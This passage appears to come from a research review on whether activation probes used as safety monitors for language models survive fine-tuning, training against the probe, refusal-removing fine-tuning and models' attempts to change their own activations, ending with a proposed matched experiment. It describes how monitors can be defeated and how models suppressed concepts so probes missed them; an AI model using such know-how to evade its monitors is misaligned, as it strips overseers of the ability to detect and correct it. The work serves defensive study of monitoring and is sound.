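These results look worse than Tsatsos's, whose frozen probes lost almost nothing when a base model became a chat model or a distilled reasoning model. This may be because Tsatsos chose a good layer for each model and averaged over eight tokens, while Duan read a single token at six fixed layers, some of them early. Duan's failures clustered at particular combinations of layer and property. Tsatsos also found that the available checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning had nearly the same activations as their base models, with a cosine of at least 0.9998 for the same prompt.

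Tsatsos also found that, under distillation, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned about as far as 38 comparison directions built from labels unrelated to safety. Ordinary training therefore seems to disturb the content a monitor needs about as much as everything else, so its effect on the monitor should not depend on whether the read-out point is known.

However, it does threaten an unused copy. Even newly trained probes lost most of RECAP's gain once the heads were removed. This is worse than drift, because no map can restore content that the activation no longer holds in readable form. In Duan's benchmark, the content mostly survived fine-tuning, and retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss in a sample of 42 cases. Content that a developer has added can therefore be more fragile than content the model developed on its own, even without an adversary.

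Training a model directly against a frozen probe quickly defeats the probe, and the damage spreads to other layers. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B against a probe at layer 19, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upward. A spare frozen probe at another layer would therefore have been a poor backup. Newly fitted linear probes did much better, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers even after a longer run of 400 updates. These figures come from a single seed.

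### Refusal layers that could be found but not defended

An obvious precaution is to protect the locations that matter. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for refusal in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six open chat models on small sets of harmful examples, after which the models almost never refused harmful requests.

A probe fitted to each original model still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones in the damaged model, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.995. But all the scores had shifted together, so the probe's original threshold classified no more than 60% of the prompts correctly in 49 of 72 cases. Resetting the threshold with benign prompts alone helped in many cases but made some worse.

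This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the base models, which had no safety training, separated the same prompts almost as well as the chat models did (0.91 to 0.94, against 0.95 to 0.98). The ability to tell such prompts apart comes mostly from pretraining and is weak evidence of whether a model will refuse.

To find where fine-tuning had disrupted refusal, Lee and colleagues copied the original model's activations into the damaged model at one layer, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying at layer 12 did almost nothing, while copying at layer 15 restored most refusals. To protect the layers located by this test, they froze layers 0 to 17, which included a small margin, and repeated the fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The model then refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before any fine-tuning. When they repeated the copying test, it restored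 refusal only at layers 27 and 28. In the other five models, refusal was also close to zero after fine-tuning with the located layers frozen, and the layer where copying restored it was above the frozen ones.

The test correctly identified where one training run removed refusal, but training could also remove it elsewhere. When all the layers were trainable, training also changed the upper ones, but those changes alone did not remove refusal, since supplying healthy activations at layer 15 restored it. When the lower layers were frozen, training changed the remaining layers more, and these larger changes were enough to remove refusal.

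Freezing did give some protection. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, as might happen by accident, the frozen Llama model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. At 15%, it refused 8% to 14%. In several models, freezing also made the answers less harmful even though they no longer counted as refusals. In some of these answers, the model restated the request and then said it was illegal. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data contains a few bad examples, but not against someone who decides how many to include.

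The result suggests that a probe at a read-out point protected from fine-tuning is useful for recognising harmful requests, but much less useful for detecting how the model will respond to them. Freezing layers 0 to 17 leaves every activation up to layer 17 unchanged for the same text, because no layer depends on those above it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could therefore freeze everything up to the read-out point, and the probe would still give each prompt the same score. But the link between that score and the model's behaviour could change, because fine-tuning can make the layers above stop using what the probe reads, or compute new things that a probe lower down cannot detect. Freezing also gives no protection against someone who has the weights and can train any layer.

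The fact that the probe still worked after fine-tuning does not prove it is robust either, because the fine-tuning in this study targeted refusal and did not reward the model for lowering the probe's score.

### Whether a model can change its own activations

Finally, a model might evade the probe by itself, without any change to its weights. Researchers study this with neurofeedback, an experiment borrowed from neuroscience. After each reply, the model sees a score computed from its own activations and has to raise or lower it.

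*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reported that models can control a limited part of their activations in this way. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) objected that an observer who saw only the text could work out what the model was supposed to do. The model might then succeed by choosing suitable words, without access to its own activations.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested whether models move their scores through the words they write or through how they process them. When models could write freely, one moved its own score by 24 points on a 100-point scale. Other models of similar skill moved that model's score about as much by writing sentences for it to process, so the effect came from the words. The researchers then fixed the sentence, so a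 model could vary only how it processed the text. Seven of ten open models showed no control. The other three showed a little, with a difference of at most about 2 points between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it.

The last tests used safety monitors and sentences that a monitor should flag, such as a deceptive answer. None of the eight models learned to lower a monitor's score, though one, Qwen3.5-27B, could raise it. Letting the models reason in writing first did not help them, and telling them how the score was computed made them do worse, if anything. This last result is the most direct evidence available on whether knowing about a read-out point helps a model evade it, and it suggests that it does not.

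This evidence comes from fairly small open models, with between 9 and 32 billion parameters. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found a clearer effect in Claude Opus 4.1, a larger model that newer ones have since overtaken. While writing an unrelated sentence, the model represented "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about aquariums than when told not to. Baldelli and colleagues also cite work in which models weakened their representation of a named concept so much that probes missed it in most trials. Suppressing a thought about aquariums is easier than lying without representing the lie, but it would be unwise to assume that this ability will stay small.

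No one seems to have run these tests on a steered model, and the outcome is hard to guess. An unused copy could be easier to change, because changing it would not degrade anything else. It could also be harder to change, if the model's ordinary computation cannot reach it.

### The missing experiment

Studies so far have compared steered and unsteered models only against an adversary that edits text. They have tested changes to the activations only on unsteered models or through ordinary training. A direct test would run the same adversary, with the same budget, against both kinds of model.

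The two models should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same text, one with auxiliary heads and one without. The content should have exact labels and matter for safety, such as whether the user has approved an action. The researchers would need to measure behaviour separately, since a probe that stops firing because the model has stopped misbehaving has not failed. They should report both the fall in each probe's AUC and its final value, because the steered model will start with a clearer signal.

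The choice of probe for scoring the result matters most. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring that fit this experiment well, each keeping less of the original probe than the one before.

| Probe applied after the attack | What it means if this probe works and those above it fail |
|---|---|
| The original probe | (The monitor still works as deployed) |
| A new linear probe at the same layer | The content is still there, along another direction |
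| A new non-linear probe at the same layer | The content is there in a form that linear probes cannot read |
| A new probe at another layer | The content is no longer readable at the read-out point, but the model still represents it |
| A probe on a different model that reads the same text | The text gives the behaviour away, whatever the attacked model represents |

The non-linear level is included because information can survive the removal of its linear trace. In an image model, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the linear trace of a picture's background at one layer. Linear probes at that layer fell to near chance, but non-linear probes still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

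If a known read-out point is easier to evade, the original probe will fail sooner on the steered model, while new probes at other layers keep working in both models. Steering would then be a poor choice for a fixed monitor but tolerable for a developer who refits probes at several layers. If new probes at other layers also fail sooner on the steered model, the harm is more serious, because steering would have made the content easier to remove from the whole network. If the steered model's probe lasts longer, the benefit of the wider margin outweighs the loss of secrecy. A third model, built so that its upper layers need the content, would show how much of the result depends on the copy being unused. Dingeto's RECAP model and its control are already a matched pair that could be used to try the method, although the content there is only which words a passage contains.
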